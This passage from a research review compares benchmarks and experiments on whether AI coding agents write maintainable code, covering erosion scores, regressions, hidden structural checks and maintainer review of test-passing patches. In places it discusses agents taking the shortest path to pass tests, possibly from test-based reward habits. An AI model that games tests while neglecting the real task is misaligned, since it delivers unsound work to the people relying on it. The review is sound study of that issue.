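*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this trouble by comparing agents with human developers on the same tasks. It uses 100 stretches of development from real Python projects, covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. On the problems they solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, which checks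 conventions such as line length and naming. But all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, a composite score that includes cyclomatic complexity, even though they started from human code with a human architecture.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' patches were more concise than the human ones, which seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench's finding of bloat. Agents may write less when a project already has helper functions, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell.

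### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three of the models. The quality prompt listed things to avoid, including huge functions, deep nesting, long if/else ladders and unusual defensive checks. The plan-first prompt told the agent to plan, write the simple solution, make sure it was correct, and then refactor. Both prompts also warned against "a ton of helper methods", which discourages breaking up large functions.

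The cells give the strict solve rate, then average erosion:

| Model | Plain prompt | Quality prompt | Plan-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2%, 0.64 | 11.2%, 0.42 | 8.2%, 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7%, 0.51 | 9.2%, 0.28 | 9.7%, 0.39 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8%, 0.49 | 9.2%, 0.21 | 8.2%, 0.29 |

With the quality prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote code with lower erosion than the human average. So these models could already write less concentrated code, but the plain prompt didn't elicit it. The improvement came at the start, and the programs then decayed about as fast as they had with the plain prompt, except for GPT 5.4's, which improved over the run. The quality prompt's list of bad habits lowers initial erosion, but it doesn't indicate when an old design no longer fits new requirements.

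Strict solve rates fell in five of the six comparisons. This loss is less certain than the gain in tidiness, because GPT 5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is 11 checkpoints, the paper lists only one run for each prompt, and one early bug can spoil several checkpoints. All three models did slightly better on the core tests under the plan-first prompt.

### Models released since mid-2026

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes newer models. Snorkel AI, a data company, supports the benchmark with a grant. A selection, with GPT 5.5 for comparison:

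| Model and effort setting | Strict | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

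The record strict rate has risen from 29 checkpoints to 32, while core rates have improved more. The remaining failures are therefore probably mostly edge cases that the specifications never mention, which a better model may have no way of guessing.

Erosion hasn't improved much either. At medium effort, GPT 6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both score 0.70, worse than GPT 5.5. Raising the effort setting lowers both scores substantially, at about three to four times the cost, but makes little difference for GPT 6 Sol (0.79 to 0.75). Models seem to sometimes use the extra computing to tidy up their code. The leaderboard gives averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code decays more slowly.

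Its verbosity figures are harder to trust. GPT 6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.16 at the highest effort, but 83% of its lines are flagged in another column. These can't both be right, because verbosity is supposed to include every flagged line.

### Does erosion cause trouble later?

So far this is evidence that agents write code with a property many engineers dislike. Whether the property matters is a separate question, and SlopCodeBench's own data are not encouraging. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures with what happened at the next checkpoint:

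| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will go well and only weakly predicts its cost. Line count predicts both better. Eight checkpoints may be too few for the damage to show. Agents may also cope with a 240-line function better than people do, in which case the harm would fall on human maintainers and no test in this benchmark would detect it.

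Hard problems may produce both more complex code and more failures, so an experiment that changes erosion directly is more informative than a correlation. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran such an experiment on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. Each time the agent changed code, it automatically received a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and a request to bring them under the limit. A control group received general advice about readable code at the same moments, without the measurements.

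The measurement feedback almost eliminated erosion. Luna's final erosion was 0.70 in the control group and close to zero with the feedback. With feedback, all four models stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Agents can clearly avoid decay on this measure if they get regular reminders. For Haiku, the general advice was nearly enough, cutting erosion by 0.38, to 0.05.

The hidden tests showed no detectable benefit. Averaged over the models, the share of tests passed rose by 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. If erosion had been causing many of the failures, removing nearly all of it should have prevented some of them.

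To check how the agents had reduced erosion, Chapados and colleagues recalculated it as if every function called from only one place were back inside its caller. Only 8 to 18% of the difference remained for the three models other than Haiku, which had little erosion left to remove. Most of the improvement therefore came from the way the score is calculated, as in the worked example, where splitting a function takes erosion from 0.8 to 0. The splits may still have been useful. Those three models' programs also had 14 to 21% fewer branches, and of the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs, which the team inspected by hand, 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. The team expects simpler code to be beneficial in much larger codebases, but that still needs testing.

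Erosion may also be a poor guide to architecture. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared how well two architectures held up as agents repeatedly changed them, and its erosion estimates pointed the opposite way from its other structural results.

### A separate check for each design decision

Because a general measure can't capture which structure a particular change calls for, *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural check written for each task. Its benchmark, NITR, has 21 small C++ projects, each built around one of nine maintenance pressures. The tasks read like ordinary feature requests and don't mention the structural requirement. A solution has to pass hidden functional tests of its behavior and a hidden structural check of how the agent achieved that behavior.

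| Maintenance pressure | What the structural check looks for | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Change locality | A small change stays in one place | 47.8% |
| Reuse | New code uses what the project already has | 31.9% |
| Responsibility | Separate concerns stay in separate parts | 15.2% |
| Extension | New behavior doesn't pile up as special cases | 41.3% |
| Interfaces | Parts expose no more than their users need | 26.1% |
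| Dependencies | Modules rely only on what they must | 4.3% |
| Testability | Tests can control things like time and randomness | 44.9% |
| State | One part clearly owns data that changes | 58.7% |
| Side effects | Logging and output stay out of the core logic | 47.8% |

In one task, the agent has to make a function called `add`, which other code already calls, work for more types of number over three steps: whole numbers, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large whole numbers. The common solution was a separate copy of the function for each type, identical except for the type's name. This passes every functional test but fails the structural check, which requires a template, a single definition that works for any type, so that the next type needs no new code. The paper's case-by-case table shows that 13 of the 23 configurations (each a model with or without agent tools) passed the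 tests but failed this check, while the paper's text gives the number as 17.

The four copies of a one-line function are a clear example of an agent filling a gap with the choice that takes the least thought, and the agent could have noticed the pattern during two further requests. The duplication is a minor problem, though, and many programmers would leave it alone.

The average configuration solved 36.2% of the tasks. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 with agent tools, solved 57.1%. The solve rate was 53.5% on single-step tasks and 20.6% on multi-step tasks.

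Most of the 308 failed attempts had broken behavior or didn't compile, so these numbers don't mainly measure bad design. Zhu and colleagues count 64 of the 483 attempts as passing the functional tests and failing only on structure, but their case-by-case table adds up to 32. By either count, basic errors accounted for roughly four fifths or more of the failures. The agents could read the project but, unlike normal coding agents, couldn't run the compiler or any tests, so they had no chance to catch such mistakes.

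The 4.3% for dependencies needs the same caution because it comes from two tasks and 46 attempts. In one of the tasks, no attempt succeeded, but none failed on structure alone. The team groups these failures with attempts that began the right abstraction but didn't carry it through the rest of the project. Similarly, in an interface task, four configurations created the intended interface but connected it incorrectly.

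The shortest-path tendency can't explain those attempts, because the agents tried the more structured design and broke it. The attempts do resemble the invented training example in which restructuring the code fails more often than direct attempts do.

Some of the structural checks search the code for particular words, such as the name of a number-parsing function outside the file that should do the parsing. The team tested the checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but a good design that nobody anticipated could still fail them. Another limitation is that each configuration attempted each task only once.

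### Starting from one's own code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called EvoClaw, directly tests whether an agent's later tasks get harder when it builds on its own work, a question the evidence above leaves open. It divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development with its own specification and tests. The agents attempted each milestone both from the real project's code at that point and from the code their own earlier milestones had left behind.

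Agents scored above 80% when they started from the real code and at most 38.03% when they built on their own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones are the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison on other tasks and found a gap of 22 to 40 percentage points for most agents.

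Deng and colleagues traced the problem to regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but broken tests piled up, and failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. Regressions were also common in SWE-CI, where most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without one, although two Claude Opus models managed more than half.

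The drop from 80% to 38% is therefore mainly evidence that agents leave bugs behind and then build on them. Bad design may well have caused some of those bugs, since scattered or duplicated code is easier to break. But an agent with an excellent design would also lose points if it introduced one serious bug early on. To separate the effects of design from those of bugs, a benchmark would need starting programs that all work and differ only in structure. CodeThread comes closer to this by measuring how agent-written code affects the next change.

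## Experiments on how agent-written code affects the next change

Researchers have tested whether weak structure makes software measurably harder to change. They compared working versions of the same program by having agents and, in one trial, people make the next change.

### Same functions, different authors

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* uses a method called CodeThread to turn ordinary benchmark tasks into two-step ones. CodeThread takes a project with a reported issue and deletes the bodies of the relevant functions, but keeps their signatures (names, inputs and declared outputs). An agent first rewrites the bodies from a description, and then an agent resolves the issue on top of that code. For comparison, the same model also resolves the issue on top of the developers' original functions. Both conditions use the same tests, so the main difference is who wrote the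 functions.

Because the signatures are fixed, the developers' architecture stays in place either way. In the web shop, the agent would be told that a function returning a customer's orders exists and which parts of the shop call it. The descriptions also leave few decisions to the agent. One, for a function in an astronomy library, lists the arguments, the errors to raise, the edge cases and four implementation steps, down to the library call for the last line. CodeThread therefore tests the code inside functions much more than architecture, and its specification gaps are far smaller than those in everyday requests.

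The experiment started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and used four models. A task was kept only if the agent's first-step code passed the project's existing tests and did not already resolve the issue. The paper says this filter kept a large majority of tasks, but its results for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, cover only 186 to 233 of 441 tasks, depending on the model. Some of the discarded attempts had broken existing behavior, so the comparison leaves out some of the agents' worst code.

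The table shows how many percentage points the share of resolved issues changed when agents built on code written by agents instead of humans. It covers only tasks that all four models could attempt. The task counts and the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (99 tasks) | SWE-Bench Multilingual (32) | SWE-Bench Pro (259) | FeatBench (16) | All 406 |
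|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

The gap disappeared in one of the 16 comparisons and reversed in three. The reversals are small. Claude gained one task on FeatBench, and GPT-5 gained one task in one comparison and two in another. But GPT-5's large loss on FeatBench is also only two tasks, and its gains and losses sum to zero. The average drop across the four models is about 5.5 points. The 13.1-point drop is stronger evidence because it amounts to 34 tasks, but it is the result for GLM only.

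The average drop was largest on refactoring tasks, which restructure existing code. It was 8.2 points on those tasks, compared with 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. That order makes sense if the inherited code matters more when a task changes more of it. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and results on them varied widely between models, from a loss of 15.7 points for GLM to a gain of 2.9 for GPT-5.

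### What predicted the failures

Including tasks that only some of the models could attempt, agents succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 292 of these (64.3%), the agent succeeded on the human-written code, and in the other 162 it succeeded on the agent-written code. The team ran each condition only once per task, so many of these differences are probably due to chance, but chance alone would have split them about evenly.

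The team then used the 405 cases with complete data to look for features that predicted which version won. It tested four standard maintainability metrics on the first-step code: cyclomatic complexity, a similar measure that penalizes nesting, a count of executable lines, and a volume score based on the number of operators and operands. None of them predicted which version won, though at least one should have if messy functions were causing the failures.

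The odds that the second change would succeed only on the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent's rewritten function checked inputs or handled errors differently, or silently substituted a default value. The odds also rose when the second change added more lines to the agent's code than to the human code, and when the task was easier. Together, these features explain only a small part of the variation in outcomes.

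In one TypeScript project, the agent's first version of a menu option added a `disabled` property that the human version didn't have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. The existing tests didn't catch this. In the second step, the agent added another option with the same property, and all nine follow-up tests failed, as they would have with a tidier function that had the same property.

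A language model assigned the labels. A human auditor checked 50 of them for whether the change involved input or error handling and confirmed 48, and a second model's labels gave a similar result. But a changed behavior can predict failure without causing it. Among 262 human-only wins in which the agent's first-step code differed in more than style, a model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 (20.6%). Nearly three quarters failed for unrelated reasons that the team did not isolate.

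### Code that was already broken

The SWE-Maintain benchmark, described in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes agent code that breaks existing tests, which CodeThread mostly excludes. It uses 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes both on code with the developers' earlier changes and on code with the agent's own earlier changes. The tests were hidden, and each task began in a fresh session. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 1,996 paired attempts in total.

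Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. CodeThread has only two steps, so it could not test whether the harm builds up.

Pan and colleagues then separated the attempts by whether the agent's starting code still passed the tests from earlier changes. The middle columns below give the share of attempts that solved the new task and passed all the earlier tests.

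| Agent's starting code | Attempts | From developers' code | From agent's own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Nobody told the agents about the earlier failures or asked for fixes, so the 1.9% is weaker evidence against them than it looks. The last column measures harm more fairly. About nine tenths of the total gap on new tasks comes from attempts that started with earlier tests failing. When the inherited code passed those tests, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

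After removing tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues conclude that working agent code carries a disadvantage of at most half a point on the combined measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

Some of the broken behavior may have come from specification gaps. Half of the instructions were 24 words or shorter, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that 137 of the 300 restate short commit titles and may leave out too much. In 26% of the inherited failures, the tests looked for a name, attribute or function signature that the agent's code didn't provide. The agent may have chosen a reasonable interface that differed from the developers'. But mismatched interfaces can't explain the whole gap, because agents still did 4.4 points worse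 on the new task when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

Agents can also copy their own mistakes. In a library that reads lists of code changes, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task, Claude Code reused that logic from the project and failed for the same reason. When it started from the developers' version, it solved the second task.

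A case from a scheduling library is closer to a design problem. The task was to make the library work with Python 3, which no longer has Python 2's `xrange` function. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, whereas Claude Code rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The developers' later commits added code that relied on the shared definition. When the agent had to extend the weekday feature, eight of ten tests failed because `xrange` was undefined. The agent's narrower fix is an example of the shortest-path tendency, but the developers had written the later code for their own version. A team working with the agent's version would have hit the error as soon as it ran the new code.

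Pan and colleagues also examined six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the code they affected. None predicted when an agent would fail building on its own working code but succeed building on the developers' code, though there were only 36 such failures. Simpler agent code was associated with the opposite outcome, in which the agent succeeded only when building on its own code.

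Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep earlier tests passing instead of reviewing agent code for style or structural drift. The advice about tests is well supported, but the evidence is too limited to justify skipping those reviews, since the median project had 1,744 lines of Python, the developers' median patch changed 17 lines, and each sequence ended after three changes.

### Clean and messy versions of the same program

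For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and external behavior, but one was messier. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean codebase by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. The agents reran the tests as they worked to check that behavior stayed the same. In one pair, the code analyzer SonarQube found 94 issues in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

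Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks, most of which involved the code that differed most between the two versions. Thirteen involved a dense function or class, 14 crossed module boundaries, and six were controls in code that was the same in both versions. The instructions described only external behavior and named no files or functions. For example, one task was to label failed job launches by the stage that had failed, so that operators could filter them on a dashboard. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

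The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. Those high pass rates left little room for improvement, and the tests did not check whether the agent had broken unrelated features. Still, a large effect on success would probably have shown up.

When working on the clean code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less uncertainty about earlier edits.

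The token savings came mainly from tasks that crossed module boundaries, where input tokens fell by 10.7%. On tasks in dense functions, they rose by 1.8%, and the agent opened 11.2% more files. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more, and the clean version used fewer on 16 of the 27 non-control tasks.

Two of the cleanups help explain the spread. In a Java library, the cleanup replaced each of two switches, both several hundred lines long, with a short dispatcher and about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In a job-management system, the cleanup added helpers around the main launch logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. Dividing up a large function, which improves SlopCodeBench's erosion score, seems to help an agent only when it makes the relevant code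 easier to find.

Comments could have distorted the comparison, since one clean version had about 8,000 more comment lines than the messy one. When Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs, the agent used 8.5% to 30.6% fewer input tokens on the clean version in three pairs and 3% more in the fourth.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they chose the repositories, built the pairs and wrote the tasks. A null result on success did not serve the company's interest, so it is easier to believe than the savings. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which links a code-quality score to the token cost of having agents review 465 agent-written pull requests, has a similar conflict of interest. It discloses that Markus Borg works for CodeScene, which developed the score.

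### When people make the next change

Even if messy code barely affects agents, it may still slow people down. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without AI assistance. In the second, 75 new participants each extended a randomly chosen solution from the first phase, without using AI.

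The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code, so the difference could easily be due to chance. CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10, averaged 8.49 on AI-assisted code and 8.44 on the other code. Median test coverage was 70% for both.

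This doesn't establish that the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also noisy, because almost half of the participants in the whole trial worked in more than one sitting and many of the recorded times are estimates that participants made afterward.

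The trial also provides little evidence about coding agents. It ran in late 2024, and the most common tools among the 39 AI-assisted solutions were GitHub Copilot (21), ChatGPT (13) and Cursor (9), with some people using several. A few participants let a tool do most of the work, but Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. So in most cases a developer still made design decisions, or at least read the code as it appeared. The application also started with only about 2,500 lines of code, and Borg and colleagues say that studying architecture requires larger systems.

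Some of the code-level results were worse for AI-assisted code. People extending it made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for other code. They also introduced a long compound condition in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for other code, typically by adding the new search option to an existing chain of checks.

In the first phase, developers working without AI moved a method to another class 1.89 times on average, compared with 0.21 times for those with AI. AI users more often made small simplifications, such as renaming or removing variables. This fits the idea that AI help leads developers to tidy code locally and leave the larger structure alone. However, participants in this phase mostly used AI if they already preferred it, so the two groups may already have had different habits.

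### Whether mess itself causes failures

In the experiments with agents, conventional measures of messy code predicted failure poorly. Complexity didn't explain CodeThread's gap, and Claude Code's pass rate was almost unchanged when the code had thousands more SonarQube issues. Chapados and colleagues nearly eliminated erosion without improving test results. Wrong behavior in the inherited code is a more reliable warning sign, whether or not a test has caught it.

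CodeThread and SWE-Maintain report different results for agent-written code that passes its tests. All of the first-step code in CodeThread passed the project's existing tests, yet agents still did about 5.5 points worse when building on it. In SWE-Maintain, the disadvantage disappeared once the earlier tests passed. The location of the next change may explain part of the difference. CodeThread's second task depends on the functions the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones. The models differ too, and one of CodeThread's four, GPT-5, had no overall gap.

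Alternatively, some of CodeThread's "working" code may already have been broken. The agent had to recreate mature functions, and the existing tests covered only part of what those functions did. The `disabled` property passed those tests but failed the next ones. If many of the unexplained failures are like this, both studies are measuring the effect of inherited bugs, and CodeThread's bugs took longer to appear. This is a guess, because only a fifth of the failures were traced to a specific difference.

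None of these experiments isolates the problem that worried Parnas, one decision spread across many places. CodeThread keeps the signatures fixed, and Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs share an architecture. The `xrange` case comes closest, and its tests didn't fail until the third task.

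## Test-passing patches judged by project standards

Django, a widely used Python web framework, had a bug that produced duplicate results from a database. A developer fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which makes the database drop repeated rows. The patch passed every test, and the project quickly accepted it. Other developers then noticed that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django sites use, and they reverted the change. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years. When someone proposed a new fix, the reviewers considered `distinct()` again, along with `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes duplicates in Python after the data arrives. They instead chose `Exists()`, which only has the database check whether a matching row exists.

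In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues gave the same bug to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent chose `distinct()`, and its patch passed all the benchmark's tests.

This looks like the shortest path because it takes one call, requires no thought about which databases people use, and visibly succeeds. But a human developer made the same choice first, and a test on PostgreSQL might have caught the wrong behavior. Yu and colleagues argue that more tests would only partly solve the problem, because reviewers also object to things tests can hardly detect, such as code that doesn't use an existing function or makes an interface inconsistent.

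### Rules hidden in review comments

For their benchmark, SWE-Shield, Yu and colleagues tried to recover such objections from the review threads of the projects' old pull requests. A language model read the threads six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion with the reviewer's reason for it. The pipeline then compared the code before and after the review to check whether the developer had followed the suggestion. Finally, it combined suggestions about the same problem into a design constraint, which states the problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and when each one applies.

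One constraint is that Django's `lock()` function should catch only `BlockingIOError`. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class, so the function could hide errors unrelated to a busy lock. The agent either didn't know the rule or didn't think about the difference. Saving effort doesn't explain the mistake very well, because the broad version is no shorter than the narrow one.

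The pipeline extracted 10,885 constraints and linked 2,458 of them to benchmark issues. Some came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, while others came from elsewhere in the project and resembled the changes in that fix. Two annotators checked every link and a third settled disagreements, which left 1,787 constraints covering 495 issues in six projects. Of these issues, 236 come from SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes change 13 lines on average, and 259 come from SWE-bench Pro, where they change 198.

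Reviewers mostly state a rule when a draft breaks it. To determine whether a developer followed a suggestion, the pipeline checks for code that violated it before the review and complied afterward. So in SWE-Shield, an agent's first submission is judged by a standard that many human first drafts also failed. Yu and colleagues found that some of the developers' accepted patches break relevant constraints too, but they give no compliance rate for human patches, so the benchmark can't show whether agents do worse than people.

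Three language models vote on whether each patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or falls outside its conditions. Two experienced developers also judged 318 patches and agreed with the models' verdicts 80.8% of the time. That is decent agreement for a matter of judgment, but an issue has 3.6 constraints on average and a patch has to satisfy every one that applies, so a single mistaken verdict can make a good patch fail.

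### Passing the tests and following the rules

In the table below, the first four rows come from the SWE-bench Pro issues and the last three from SWE-bench Verified. The second and third number columns don't add up to 100% because some patches had no applicable constraint.

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Met every applicable constraint | Broke at least one | Passed and met every one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
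| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 4.7% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 7.5% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 13.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 22.5% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 25.6% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 34.6% |

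Live-SWE-agent passed the tests on 77.0% of issues, but only 34.6% of its patches both passed and met every applicable constraint. The difference overstates the number of bad patches because it includes patches that had no applicable constraint. Among patches with at least one applicable constraint, the share that complied fully ranged from 43% to 57% across the seven agents.

The four SWE-agent rows use the same agent program, so they show the effect of a better model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its compliance was less than nine points higher.

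Yu and colleagues also tested whether patches that pass are more likely to comply. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It ranged from 0 to 0.12 across the seven agents, and no value was statistically significant at the 5% level. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 52.8% of passing patches met every applicable constraint, compared with 48.3% of failing patches.

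The real link between passing tests and respecting a project's design may be somewhat stronger than reported. According to the paper, its analysis excludes patches with no applicable constraint, but the published values match the table's numbers when those patches are counted as violations. Mistakes by the judging models would also make the link look weaker than it is. Still, these test results are of very little help in judging whether a patch respects a project's design.

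The four models running in SWE-agent broke 377 different constraints between them, but all four broke only 35 of these (9.3%). Yu and colleagues emphasize this shared core and suggest that it reflects project-specific knowledge that models don't pick up in training. The small size of the core matters too. If every agent reliably took the same cheapest route, one would expect them to break more of the same rules. (A model can also avoid breaking a rule by writing a patch to which the rule doesn't apply, so the overlap is only a rough guide.)

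### Telling the agent which rules apply

If agents break these rules only because they don't know them, stating the rules should fix most violations. Yu and colleagues tried this by giving the agents the constraints for each issue and telling them to revise their first patches.

The share of patches that broke a constraint fell for every model, but not by much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest reduction, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 39.9% to 35.3%. No model got below 30%. GPT-5's pass rate improved slightly, while the other models passed fewer tests than before.

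The remaining violations are surprising because the agents already had, in effect, the criteria for judging their patches. In one case, a constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. The agent recognized this but did not make reuse its main approach, so the code still fell back on its own local version in some situations.

Habits learned from test-based rewards could produce this result, but so could more ordinary causes. Some of the remaining violations are probably errors by the judge, which guidance could not remove. Revising a finished patch may also be harder than following a rule from the start, because the agent has to undo decisions that already work. The loss of passing tests fits that explanation. Because no group of agents revised their patches without seeing the rules, comparing first and revised patches can't separate the effect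 of the guidance from that of a second attempt. Experiments that write structural requirements into the original task avoid the problem of undoing finished work.

### What four maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used actual maintainers as reviewers rather than substituting a language model that applies a rule mined from old comments. Four maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each one or request changes, without being told which pull requests came from agents. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

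As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

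Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, so they turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had already accepted. Most of those rejected patches were nearly good enough. On average, the maintainers rated human patches as 90% of the way to something they would merge. The standard also varies between projects, or at least between reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest each had only one. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

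However, fussiness about details doesn't explain the result for agents. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level. The models' scores were again roughly half of their scores on the tests alone.

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards; damage to other code; or failure to solve the reported issue properly. Only the first is clearly about how the agent wrote the code. The other two are functional faults that the tests missed, so METR's result does not show that half of working patches are badly designed.

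The reasons patches failed changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which suggests that poor code quality depends on how a company trains its models and can be reduced. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores.

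These fixes were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for architectural decisions. The study is better evidence of whether agents write local fixes to a project's standards than of whether they can divide a system into sensible parts.

METR stresses that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The human patches in the baseline had already been revised this way, so the study compares the agents' first submissions with humans' finished work. METR says it is not claiming that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

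### Relying on the first attempt

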